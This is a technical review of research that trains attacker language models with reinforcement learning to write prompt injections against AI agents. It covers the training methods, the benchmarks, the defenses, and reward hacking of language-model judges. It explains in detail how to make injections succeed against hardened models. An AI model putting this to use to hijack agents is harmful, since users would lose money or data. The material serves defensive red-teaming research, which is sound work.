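# Attacker models trained with reinforcement learning for prompt injection

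## Prompt injection and how an attacker model is trained

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in content an AI agent will read, hoping that the agent will obey it against its user's wishes. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by reading mail, moving files, booking a hotel or sending money. Since 2024, researchers and AI developers have been training other language models to write injections. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The purpose is mostly defensive, since testing a claim that an agent ignores injections requires a strong attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fixed list of known attacks cannot adequately test such a claim.

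Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, discusses a meeting and then asks whoever is processing the mail to forward the quarterly budget file to an outside address. The assistant receives both the user's request and the stranger's email as text, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. If the assistant calls its forwarding tool with that file and address, the injection has worked, and the user may never notice.

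This is indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives through a third party. Later papers usually cite *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) for it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from direct prompt injection, in which the end user types the hostile text, for instance to misuse a translation service.

Jailbreaking is a different problem, though the same papers often treat both. A jailbreaker is a user trying to get past the developer's rules, typically to obtain harmful text, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. The two attacks also differ in the feedback an attacker can learn from. Automated jailbreak methods push a model toward general compliance, for example by raising the probability that its reply opens with an agreeable phrase. That probability is continuous, so an optimizer can measure partial progress. An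 injection has to produce one specific tool call with the correct parameters, and Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, point out that a more compliant model does not necessarily make the right call. Even a small omission can make an attempt fail. When Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, had GPT-4 draft attacker instructions, about 30% lacked some detail that the tool required, such as the currency in which to sell a bitcoin holding, and the agent had to stop and ask.

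The attacker model is the language model being trained. The target is the model or agent under attack, including any defense it has, and the injection goal is the action or output the attacker wants from it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the target carries out the injection goal. ASR@1 allows one attempt per case, while ASR@10 counts a case as a success if at least one of ten attempts works, so the same attacker can score much higher on ASR@10. Utility is the share of the user's own tasks that the target completes, with or without an attack under way.

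### One training step

The attacker model can be quite small. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Their method, RL-Hammer, is a simple example of the training loop.

A training step begins with an injection goal, such as unlocking the user's front door. The attacker model writes eight different injections for that goal. The training code puts each one into the output of a tool and runs the target model, which reads that output. A parser then searches the target's reply for the tool call the attacker wanted, with the right parameters. Each trial of one injection is called a rollout, and in the basic version it earns a reward of 1 if the call is there and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues process eight goals at a time and go through 310 training cases 40 times, for a total of roughly 99,000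 injections in a full run.

The update follows Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same input. If r_i is the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In a group of eight injections with one success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful injection gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. With four successes, the advantages are +1 and −1. The update makes injections with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Because the reward comes only after the whole injection is finished, every word in it gets the same credit, including words that had no effect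 on the outcome. If all eight injections fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This is usual early in training against a strong defense.

Clipping and a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty also limit how much training changes the attacker. Clipping uses the ratio of an injection's probability under the new attacker to its probability under the version that wrote it. It removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1, so one lucky batch cannot change the model very far. The KL penalty grows as the attacker's outputs drift from those of the model it started as. This stabilizes training but also keeps the attacker from specializing as much as it should, and RL-Hammer omits the penalty.

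Other algorithms could replace GRPO. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) needs a separate model that predicts future reward, which Wen and colleagues describe as unstable and compute-intensive to train in this setting. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse examples, which someone has to assemble. GRPO needs only the group of attempts and their rewards.

The success check deserves some scrutiny because the attacker will learn whatever the check rewards. A check that parses tool calls is hard to fool. When the injection goal is a piece of text rather than an action, researchers tend to ask another language model whether the attack succeeded. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini this way in its evaluation. Nasr and colleagues warn that such raters are themselves vulnerable to adversarial text, and they verified their own successful attacks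 by hand.

### What the attacker can see

Most of these attackers work in a black-box setting. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the target's parameters and can compute gradients through them. A black-box attacker with logits sees the target's score for each possible next word. An attacker with generation-only access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The training loop above needs only this last level, so it can run against commercial models whose weights are secret.

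The "black-box" setting still involves some generous assumptions. A stranger who plants an email normally cannot read the assistant's reply. Chen and colleagues assume only that the attacker can detect whether the injected action happened, which is plausible when the action is an email to the attacker's own address. They treat knowing whether the user's task also succeeded as a stronger assumption, realistic for a developer testing its own product or an attacker practicing on a private copy. Training also requires many queries, and Wen and colleagues concede that a provider may notice and ban an account that sends so many hostile ones. The setting is realistic, though, for a developer attacking its own agent.

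### Templates, search and trained attackers

The simplest alternative to a trained attacker is a template, which is fixed text written by a person with a slot where the tester inserts each injection goal. Some common templates contain an instruction to disregard earlier instructions, while others present the goal as an urgent message that must be handled before the user's task. Filling in a template takes almost no compute, but the template doesn't adapt to the defense being tested.

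Search methods adapt to the target's responses. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) and PAIR, two methods borrowed from jailbreaking, a helper model proposes an injection, sees how the target responds, and revises it. Nasr and colleagues use a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the mutations. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) also searches separately for each case, but it needs white-box access because it uses gradients to swap individual tokens. Nasr and colleagues report that it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each for a suffix of only 20 tokens. None of these methods updates the weights of its helper model, if it uses one. Each search produces only a finished string, so the next case starts more or less from scratch.

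A trained attacker stores what it has learned in its weights, so it can write an injection for a new goal in one pass, without querying the target again. Most of the computation and querying happens during training. However, AutoInject, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses training as a form of search, running GRPO separately on each pairing of a user task with an injection goal, with a budget of 260 queries. Chen and colleagues also test whether the resulting strings work elsewhere.

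### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Two public test beds supply many of the numbers in this field, and they measure rather different things.

InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows an attacker's instruction hidden in content it fetches. Zhan and colleagues combined 17 user requests, each of which makes the agent fetch outside content such as a product review or a shared note, with 62 attacker instructions, for 1,054 cases. Each case starts after the agent has called the user's tool and received the poisoned result. For the 30 instructions that harm the user directly, the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to call the harmful tool. For the other 32, which steal data, the agent must call a tool to retrieve the data, receive a response simulated by GPT-4, and then send the data to the attacker. The published attack success rate (ASR) excludes replies that Zhan and colleagues could not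 parse. By this measure, attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded 24% of the time, and 47% when a stock override phrase preceded the instruction.

In Wen and colleagues' version, the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants. They rightly call this a worst case, since an agent with only one alternative is easier to steer. Their split of 310, 100 and 100 cases adds up to 510, the number of direct-harm cases (17 × 30), so it presumably excludes the two-stage thefts.

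AgentDojo tests agents on complete tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with 74 tools and 97 user tasks, some of which take up to 18 tool calls. The injection is placed somewhere an outsider could plausibly write to, such as an email body, and the agent has to reach it while doing the user's task. Fixed code then inspects the state of the environment to determine whether the attack succeeded, for example whether money was transferred or an email was sent. A similar function checks whether the agent completed the user's task. AgentDojo doesn't use a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

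AgentDojo reports utility without an attack, utility under attack, and attack success rate (ASR). In 2024, models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and the built-in attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack, because weaker models are also worse at carrying out the attacker's task.

An attacker's AgentDojo score should not be read against 100%, because agents don't carry out all of the attacker's instructions even when the user appears to have given them. When Wen and colleagues tested this, GPT-4o carried out only 63% of the instructions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. Small differences between papers also mean little, because papers don't all use the same set of cases. The first version of AgentDojo had 629, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives over 900 combinations,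 and some papers run only a sample or a single environment to save money. The benchmark is still in use. *StepGuard* (2026) reports results on it and on AgentDyn, a newer test with longer workflows and with third-party instructions that the agent should follow.

### The defenses under test

Some defenses train the target model to ignore instructions in untrusted content. The instruction hierarchy, from Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, ranks text by its source, with the developer's system message highest, the user's messages next and tool output lowest. The model learns to follow lower-ranked instructions that agree with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflict. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as a conflict. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on such examples and found it much more robust, including to attack types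 absent from the training data, though it also refused some harmless requests.

According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), providers now routinely train models to follow this ranking, and ordinary chat logs reinforce it because the model in them nearly always follows the system message. If an attacker can forge the markers that separate roles, so that tool output looks like a system message, the same training makes the model more likely to follow the forged message.

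*SecAlign* (2024) introduced a defense of the same name that uses preference training. Special delimiters mark where trusted instructions end and untrusted data begins, and a filter removes those delimiters from the data so that attackers can't fake them. The developers then simulate injections by pasting a stray instruction into the data. In one sample, the user wants a Python function that tests for prime numbers, and the data also asks whether dinosaurs exist. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches the model to prefer the response that follows the trusted request over the one that answers the stray question. The developers build these response pairs by concatenating strings, without human labeling. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes SecAlign's attack success rate (ASR) as close to 0% against both hand-crafted attacks and GCG.

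Meta-SecAlign applies the recipe to full-size open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues report that the larger one keeps the utility of Llama 3.3 70B and holds ASR to 2% or less on several agent benchmarks. The attacks in those benchmarks did not adapt to the model. Some of the people who built Meta-SecAlign also worked on RL-Hammer, which attacks it.

Detectors are separate models or rules that flag suspicious text before the target model acts, without changing the target itself. Several popular ones, including Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small classifiers fine-tuned on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. A perplexity filter is a cruder detector that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, so it catches the gibberish that GCG tends to produce but lets fluent sentences through. Developers can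 also ask a general-purpose model whether a passage contains an injection. StepGuard runs its check later in the process, just before a tool call runs. All of these detectors face a tradeoff between missing attacks and raising false alarms on ordinary content.

### From chatbots to agents

The idea of training one language model to attack another is older than prompt injection. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model to write questions that would make a 280-billion-parameter chatbot say something offensive. The reward was a classifier's score of the chatbot's replies. Questions from an untrained attacker drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time, while those from the best attacker trained with reinforcement learning did so over 40% of the time. But 78% of that attacker's questions contained the word "invisible".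 Training had converged on one line of questioning that worked, despite a KL penalty meant to prevent this. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) calls the paper seminal and starts from this lack of exploration.

Researchers began using reinforcement learning to train attacker models for prompt injection in 2024. To make training data for the instruction hierarchy, Wallace and colleagues trained a model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for confusing the base model. Their paper describes the method in a few sentences.

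*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to attack web agents by hiding text in parts of a page's code that the browser does not display, so that an agent asked to buy Microsoft shares, for example, would buy NVIDIA shares instead. A language model drafted candidate injections, which were labeled successes or failures according to how the agent behaved. The attacker model trained first on the successes alone and then on both, using direct preference optimization (DPO). It reached a 97.5% attack success rate (ASR) over 440 tasks against an agent built on GPT-4V. *AdvAgent* calls this reinforcement learning, though the attacker learned from a batch of attempts gathered beforehand rather than from new attempts of its own. The attack also changed only one argument of an action the agent was already about to take.

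Two months later, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, described what they believed to be the first method for automated red teaming of indirect injection, though AdvAgent makes that claim doubtful. Their method can reward many different goals at once. A language model invents the goals, such as getting the target to urge daily exercise, and writes a yes-or-no grading question for each. Another model's answer is the reward. The goals in their examples concern what the target writes, not which tools it calls.

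The attackers of October 2025, RL-Hammer and the reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues, combined live feedback from the target with GRPO. AutoInject and PISmith followed in early 2026. The earlier AdvAgent had attacked agents protected by at most a cautionary prompt, but these newer attackers targeted models trained specifically to ignore injected instructions. Against such models, almost every early attempt receives zero reward.

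## Why a success-only reward teaches the attacker little

The basic reward is 1 if the target carries out the injection goal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the goal is to send $500 to a particular account. An injection earns 0 if the agent ignores it, if the agent opens the payment tool but enters the wrong amount, or if the agent stops to ask the user what to do. (Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which AgentDojo isn't built to handle.) A person writing injections by hand would count the second and third outcomes as progress, but the reward doesn't distinguish them from the first.

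Some attackers can't observe even that number. An outsider can't read the agent's replies, so they have to infer the result from the attack's effects, such as a forwarded file arriving in their inbox. If the goal is to unlock a stranger's front door or delete an allergy from a health record, two examples from Wen and colleagues, a distant attacker would probably see nothing. An outsider with such a goal would have to train on a private copy of the agent and hope that the attacks also work on the real agent.

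### Checking a tool call and judging a text

When a parser checks the tool calls, the attacker's phrasing cannot influence the check directly, so the attacker earns the reward only by getting the target to produce the call. The parser is more likely to reject a successful attack than to accept a failed one. A strict comparison may reject a call that does what the attacker wanted but formats an argument differently, which makes an already rare reward slightly rarer.

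Training can find text that a language-model judge scores incorrectly. Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges answers with no content, such as a lone colon or a stock opening line. The judges accepted some of these as correct up to 80% of the time, even though they were also given the correct answer.

Those were fixed strings, whereas *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained against a judge. The judge, which had 1.5 billion parameters, scored the model's answers to grade-school math problems from 1 to 5. Its scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the model began padding its answers with brackets and HTML tags.

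A much larger judge can still make mistakes. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, studied attacks on the guardrails of financial-services models. They reviewed a set of cases themselves and found that the judge Opus, a large model from Anthropic, sometimes counted an attack as successful when the response had not broken the policy. Other apparent successes came from attacks that left out the personal data they were supposed to contain.

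Researchers still need judges when the goal is a piece of text, because a parser can't determine whether a paragraph praises a product. In 13 of PISmith's benchmarks, which involve answering questions and summarizing documents, the attacker wants the target to include a phishing link, praise a product, or falsely claim that the user's subscription has lapsed or the system is down. Yin and colleagues tell their judge, GPT-4o-mini, to accept any response that follows the main intent, even if some details differ. This is looser than AgentDojo's check, which requires the exact recipient and amount. If the same judge also supplied the training reward, as seems likely, any weakness in it that the attacker learned to exploit would have raised the attacker's test score too.

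### How often a group contains a success

GRPO learns by comparing the rollouts in a group, so it needs groups with mixed results. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, a follow-up to PISmith by some of the same people, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If each of K rollouts succeeds with probability s, the share of informative groups is

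1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

The last term is the chance that every rollout succeeds, which is negligible when success is rare. The table shows the formula's results for groups of eight rollouts. Its last column shows how many groups would be informative in a training run as long as RL-Hammer's (310 cases, 40 times each, for 12,400 groups) if the attacker never improved.

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Share of groups that are informative | Informative groups in 12,400 |
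|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | about 7,060 |
| 1% | 7.7% | about 960 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | about 10 |

The assumption is pessimistic, since each informative group should make the next success slightly more likely. But at a 0.1% success rate, the attacker needs about 125 groups on average, or 1,000 queries, to get its first success, and about 77% of AutoInject's runs would use up their 260 queries without one.

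The formula also overestimates the share of informative groups, because injection goals differ in difficulty. Suppose the average success rate of 1% comes from one goal in ten that works 10% of the time and nine that never work. Then only 5.7% of groups are informative, compared with 7.7% if all the goals were equally hard. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that uneven difficulty always lowers the share, and the effect can be large. On grade-school math with groups of two, the average success rate implied that 56% of groups would be uninformative (all correct or all wrong), but the measured figure was 90%.

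Larger groups don't solve the problem. With 64 rollouts and a 0.1% chance of success, 6.2% of groups are informative, but each group needs eight times as many queries as a group of 8, so successes per query stay the same. Yin and colleagues point out that two methods used when training models on math don't work well here: picking easier problems, and replacing uninformative groups with new samples. The target's defense sets the difficulty, and nearly the whole batch would have to be replaced.

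### What a group of failures contributes

When every rollout in a group fails, each gets zero advantage only because GRPO scores rollouts relative to each other. Nie and colleagues instead used a fixed scale of +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, so training on a group of failures still makes those outputs less likely. With groups of four, their math model reached 73.8% accuracy, against 28.4% with the usual advantage. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller (85.8% against 81.7%).

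Steering the attacker away from failed injections probably wouldn't help much against a strong defense. The math model could already solve about a quarter of the problems before training, so when it was steered away from wrong answers, it had a good chance of landing on a right one. If 999 injections in 1,000 fail, steering the attacker away from eight of them gives it almost no information about what to try instead.

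*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that the KL penalty, if training keeps it, still contributes to the update when the advantage is zero. An attacker that has learned something from a rare success may therefore drift back toward the starting model during the long run of failures that follows.

### Do failures drown out a rare success?

Yin and colleagues also argue that even when the attacker finds a success, the many failures dominate the gradient and dilute the success's signal. The arithmetic within a single group contradicts this. With one success in eight, the seven failures have advantages of about −0.38 each, and their total of −2.65 exactly cancels the success's +2.65.

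The advantages also cancel for any other mix of successes and failures. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the general rule that the advantage of a success is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. PISmith uses groups of 15, where a lone success gets +3.74 and each failure gets −0.27. Standard GRPO therefore already gives each success more weight when successes are rarer, and the successes in a mixed group always carry half of the total weight.

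Any dilution must therefore come from somewhere else, most obviously from averaging over groups. If only one group in a batch of eight contains a success, the other seven contribute zeros, and the average update is an eighth of that group's update. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, which would undo some of this shrinkage, but they can't change the balance between the reward and the other terms in the loss. A KL penalty or entropy bonus applies to every rollout, including those in groups where the reward contributes nothing, so these terms outweigh the reward more as successes become rarer. Yin and colleagues come close to this explanation when they write that advantages remain small under sparse reward. That is true of the batch average, but the success itself has an unusually large advantage.

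Noise may also limit what the attacker learns. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but each one multiplies the gradient of a different text, so the updates don't cancel. The single update toward the success is added to seven updates away from failures, which point in different directions.

Yin and colleagues found that multiplying the advantage of rare successes produced a much better attacker, which is good evidence that successes should get extra weight. It doesn't show that failures in the same group caused the weaker learning without the multiplier, because the multiplier would also compensate for averaging over groups without a success. Separating the two effects would require measuring how much each contributes to the gradient.

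### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It is high when the attacker might write many different injections for a goal, and it falls to zero when the attacker always writes the same one. Yin and colleagues argue that sparse reward drives entropy down through a feedback loop.

The loop starts when an injection succeeds by luck. Suppose it opens with a polite greeting and gets a large positive advantage. GRPO credits every word equally, so the greeting becomes more probable whether or not it contributed to the success, and more of the next rollouts open the same way. If the greeting works for only a few injection goals, the attacker needs to find something better for the rest, but it now samples fewer alternatives. Eventually the eight rollouts in a group are nearly identical, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The advantages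 then go to zero, and training stalls with whatever pattern the attacker found first.

An attacker collapses onto a single pattern only after at least a few successes. One that never succeeds gets no reward signal, so it stays roughly where it began. Collapse does damage when it happens too early. RL-Hammer's best attackers also settle on one pattern each, but by then the pattern works almost everywhere.

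The KL penalty looks as though it should prevent this, because it contains an entropy term. If π is the attacker and π_ref is the model it started as, then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the attacker's entropy. The second term, the cross-entropy, is large when the attacker writes text to which the starting model assigns low probability. Minimizing the penalty raises entropy, which helps exploration, but it also keeps the attacker close to the starting model. Yin and colleagues object to this second effect. Staying close is useful when training a chatbot, because the starting model already behaves well, but the attacker's starting model writes injections that fail, so a strong penalty discourages the changes the attacker needs to make.

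A weak penalty may not prevent collapse. If the attacker always writes the same sentence, its entropy is zero and the penalty equals the negative log of that sentence's probability under the starting model. This amount is fixed and fairly small for an ordinary fluent sentence, so a frequent enough reward can outweigh it.

Yin and colleagues argue against the KL penalty in an appendix but don't test the argument there, so the evidence comes from other experiments. Their plain-GRPO attacker kept the penalty, and its entropy still collapsed. The same had happened in 2022 to the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained, which overused the word "invisible". Wen and colleagues varied the penalty's weight and found that larger weights gave consistently lower rewards. Even a weight of 0.01 gave a clearly lower reward than no penalty. Their experiment measured reward rather than entropy, so it is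 more direct evidence that the penalty holds the attacker back than that it fails to keep outputs varied.

### How plain GRPO performs

Wen and colleagues first ran GRPO without any of their additions. The attacker reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no special defense, but its ASR stayed near zero against Meta-SecAlign-8B even after extensive training.

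Yin and colleagues found much the same with larger groups and a different attacker, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On Meta-SecAlign-8B, the mean reward stayed near zero while entropy collapsed. After 15,000 training queries, the attacker had an average ASR@1 of 5% across the 13 text benchmarks, compared with 7% for a fixed template that combines several stock tricks.

The scores for ten attempts hint that this attacker's outputs varied little. It had an ASR@1 of 10% and an ASR@10 of 26% on the kind of question-answering task it had trained on. If the ten attempts were independent and each had a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 65% of cases. The ASR@10 could be lower than that because the ten injections were nearly identical, or because a few cases were easy and the rest close to impossible.

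Plain GRPO works against some defended models. On InjecAgent, Yin and colleagues report an ASR@1 of 61% against GPT-4.1-nano and 46% against GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, but only 11% against GPT-5-nano and 6% against Meta-SecAlign-8B. This split roughly follows the success rates of simple template attacks, which worked 1% to 3% of the time against the first two models and at most 1% against the other two. With groups of 15, a 2% chance of success per rollout makes about a quarter of groups informative, which is apparently enough to get training started. However, the pattern is based on only four targets, and a template's success rate is only a rough guide to the untrained attacker's.

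Newer models have made the problem worse. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues trained attackers directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, using the full PISmith and RL-Hammer methods, which both include measures against sparse reward. They tested the attackers on AgentDyn's 560 cases, with ten injections per case, and neither method succeeded once against either target. Methods that make better use of rare successes cannot help when there are none, so the paper starts with easier targets.

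### Rewards for format and for the user's task

One response to a sparse reward is to add a second one that the attacker can earn more often. Wen and colleagues wanted the attacker to enclose its injection between two markers, because otherwise it sometimes produced endless repetition or gibberish. They added a bonus for correct formatting, which the attacker received whether or not the attack worked. The attacker quickly learned to format its output but neglected the attack, and its success rate stayed low even when the bonus was small.

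The advantage formula explains why shrinking the bonus didn't help. If all eight attacks in a group fail but four are correctly formatted, a bonus of 0.05 gives a mean reward of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so the formatted rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A bonus of 0.5 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. In any group without a successful attack, GRPO therefore rewards only formatting, however small the bonus. The formula doesn't explain why success stayed low afterward, since the bonus cancels once every rollout is correctly formatted. Perhaps the attacker had lost too much variety by then. Wen and colleagues settled on giving a reward of 1 only when an injection both succeeds and has the right format, which avoids the problem but doesn't make the reward any less sparse.

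Chen and colleagues' AutoInject adds a reward for utility. The attacker model gets 0.7 if the agent carries out the injection goal and 0.3 if the agent also completes the user's own task. If the injection goal is to send money and the user asked for a hotel booking, the best attack gets the agent to do both, leaving the user with little reason to check. An outside attacker usually can't tell whether the hotel was booked, and in that case Chen and colleagues leave out the utility reward.

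The utility reward could go wrong in the same way as the format bonus. If every attack in a group fails, the rollouts that left the user's task intact still earn 0.3 and the others earn nothing, so GRPO reinforces injections that the agent ignores. Chen and colleagues don't report this happening. AutoInject also has another model compare each injection with the best one so far, and this comparison carries the largest weight early in training, when the risk is greatest.

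Chen and colleagues report that utility under attack sometimes exceeded utility without an attack. For GPT-5-nano it was 90.2%, against 80.4% with no attack. They attribute the gain to the utility reward, but their counting method suggests another explanation. A case counts as preserving utility if any successful injection also left the user's task complete, so the attacker gets many chances at a task that the agent might fail on a single run. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, GPT-5-nano's utility was 87.5% both with the full method and when they removed the training and the comparison model. For GPT-4.1-nano, however, the full method raised utility from 50.4% to 62.5%.

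## Three ways to train through rare success

If every injection in a group fails, GRPO learns nothing from that group. The three methods published between October 2025 and March 2026 deal with this differently. RL-Hammer also tries each injection on a weaker model, where some attempts will work. AutoInject uses another language model to judge which failed attempts look closest to working. PISmith still rewards only success, but changes the update so that the attacker keeps varying its attempts and learns more from each success.

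### RL-Hammer: an easy target next to the robust one

Wen and colleagues first tried training the attacker on an easy model and then moving it to a robust one. An attacker trained on a small Llama model earned almost no reward from GPT-4o, even when training continued on GPT-4o itself. But partway through training on an easy model, the attacker occasionally wrote injections that also worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B. It wasn't rewarded for keeping those strategies, and by the end of training it had overfitted to the easy model.

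RL-Hammer therefore tries every injection on both models in the same run, and gives partial reward for beating one of them:

| The injection succeeds on | Reward |
|---|---|
| both targets | 1 |
| only the robust target | α |
| only the easy target | 1 − α |
| neither target | 0 |

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Wen and colleagues also describe the reward as the fraction of targets beaten, which means α = 0.5 for two targets. Their easy target is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model the attacker also starts from.

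If none of the eight injections in a group beats the robust target, training against that target alone gives all eight an advantage of zero. If the easy model is added and three of the injections beat it, those three earn 0.5 each and the other five earn 0. The advantages are then +1.29 and −0.77, so the attacker can learn from the group. Later in training, one of the three might beat the robust target too. The rewards are then 1, 0.5, 0.5 and five zeros, which gives advantages of +2.12, +0.71 and −0.71. The update moves the attacker mainly toward the injection that beat both models.

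α makes no difference in the earlier group, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. α matters only once some injection beats the robust target. With α = 0.9, the two injections in the later group that beat only the easy model would get an advantage of −0.15, so training would push the attacker slightly away from them.

When an attacker isn't earning the real reward, it learns to earn any easier one instead, which is why the formatting bonus did so much damage. Success against an easy model is a better substitute reward than good formatting, since some of what works on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also works on robust models. How much transfers depends on the pair of models. An attacker trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone succeeded in 43% of test cases against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which is also a Llama model, but in none against GPT-4o. For GPT-5, Wen and colleagues added GPT-5-mini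 to the training targets, presumably because Llama was too different from GPT-5.

The easy target also stops helping once the attacker always beats it. Every injection then earns at least 0.5, so a group with no success on the robust target has equal rewards again. The attacker has to find an injection that works on the robust target before that happens.

Wen and colleagues report their ablations as training curves, so each part's contribution is hard to quantify. When the attacker trained against only the robust target, its reward stayed close to zero, but when it trained against both targets, its reward on the easy one rose and its reward on the robust one followed. The researchers also tried a "hard" reward, presumably 1 for beating both models and 0 for anything less. With this reward, the attacker learned much more slowly and ended with substantially weaker attacks. That fits the example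 above, where a hard reward would have given the earlier group eight zeros.

RL-Hammer's two smaller changes are dropping the KL penalty and rewarding only correctly formatted injections. Dropping the penalty also saves memory, since the training code no longer has to run the starting model at every step. The format requires the attacker to write out its strategy before the injection. Wen and colleagues say that without this rule, the attacker produced long, repetitive outputs that made training less efficient and the attacks worse, but their ablation curve shows only output length.

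### AutoInject: ranking the failures

AutoInject, which Chen and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gets its partial credit from a judge instead of a second target. The attacker is a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that writes only a suffix of at most 30 tokens. The code attaches this suffix to a fixed AgentDojo template written to look like a message from the user.

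During training on a pairing of a user task and an injection goal, the code keeps track of the best suffix so far. For each new suffix, a feedback model (GPT-4o-mini) receives the user's task, the injection goal, the new suffix and the best one. It reasons about which suffix is more likely to work, then ends its answer with a 1 if the new one is better and a 0 if not. The code computes a preference score from the probabilities the feedback model assigned to those two digits, rescaled to sum to 1, rather than from the chosen digit alone. The score can be 0.3 or 0.6 even when both suffixes failed, so it can distinguish between failures.

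The full reward is

R = α · r_sec + β · r_util + γ · r_pref

Here r_sec is 1 if the agent carried out the injection goal, r_util is 1 if it also completed the user's task, and r_pref is the preference score. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.7 and β to 0.3. This α is unrelated to RL-Hammer's. They start γ at 0.8 and lower it to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 once the attacker has used 10%, 30% and 50% of its query budget. With a budget of 260 queries, those changes come after 26, 78 and 130 queries.

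The schedule is meant to reduce reliance on the judge as real successes appear, but it does so only in groups with mixed outcomes. At γ = 0.8, a failed suffix with a preference score of 1 outranks a successful one with a score of 0, and at γ = 0.1 it can't. If all eight suffixes in a group fail and the user's task comes out the same way each time, the schedule has no effect. Preference scores ranging from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, give the same advantages whether they are multiplied by 0.8 or by 0.1. The judge's scores then determine the whole reward signal for that group, even at the end of training.

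The judge can be wrong about the target. Chen and colleagues instruct it to favor suffixes that use more sophisticated patterns, such as encoding and obfuscation, so the preference score partly reflects what they expected to work, though a target might be vulnerable to something much plainer.

Chen and colleagues ran the ablation on AgentDojo's 144 banking cases:

| Version | ASR, GPT-4.1-nano | ASR, GPT-5-nano | 95% interval, GPT-5-nano |
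|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.69% | 36.57% | 29% to 45% |
| Without feedback | 95.14% | 25.00% | 19% to 33% |
| Without GRPO | 88.32% | 19.44% | 14% to 27% |
| Without both | 90.51% | 17.36% | 12% to 24% |

In the version without GRPO, the attacker's weights stay frozen. The attacker still writes suffixes, the judge still compares them, and the attacker's prompt still contains the best one found so far. This version is therefore a search method in which a language model proposes the candidates.

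On GPT-5-nano, feedback raises the success rate of a frozen attacker by about 2 points, or three cases out of 144, but adds almost 12 points when the attacker is being trained. We would expect this if the judge helps mainly by giving GRPO differences to learn from. GPT-4.1-nano left little room for improvement, since a frozen attacker without feedback already succeeded in about 90% of cases.

The evidence for feedback is weaker than the evidence for training. The intervals for the full method and the version without feedback overlap. A simple test that treats the two runs as independent gives p ≈ 0.03, and the settings list a single random seed. The three ablated results on GPT-5-nano correspond to 36, 28 and 25 successes out of 144, but the full method's 36.57% would be 52.7 successes, so the full run may have covered a slightly different number of cases.

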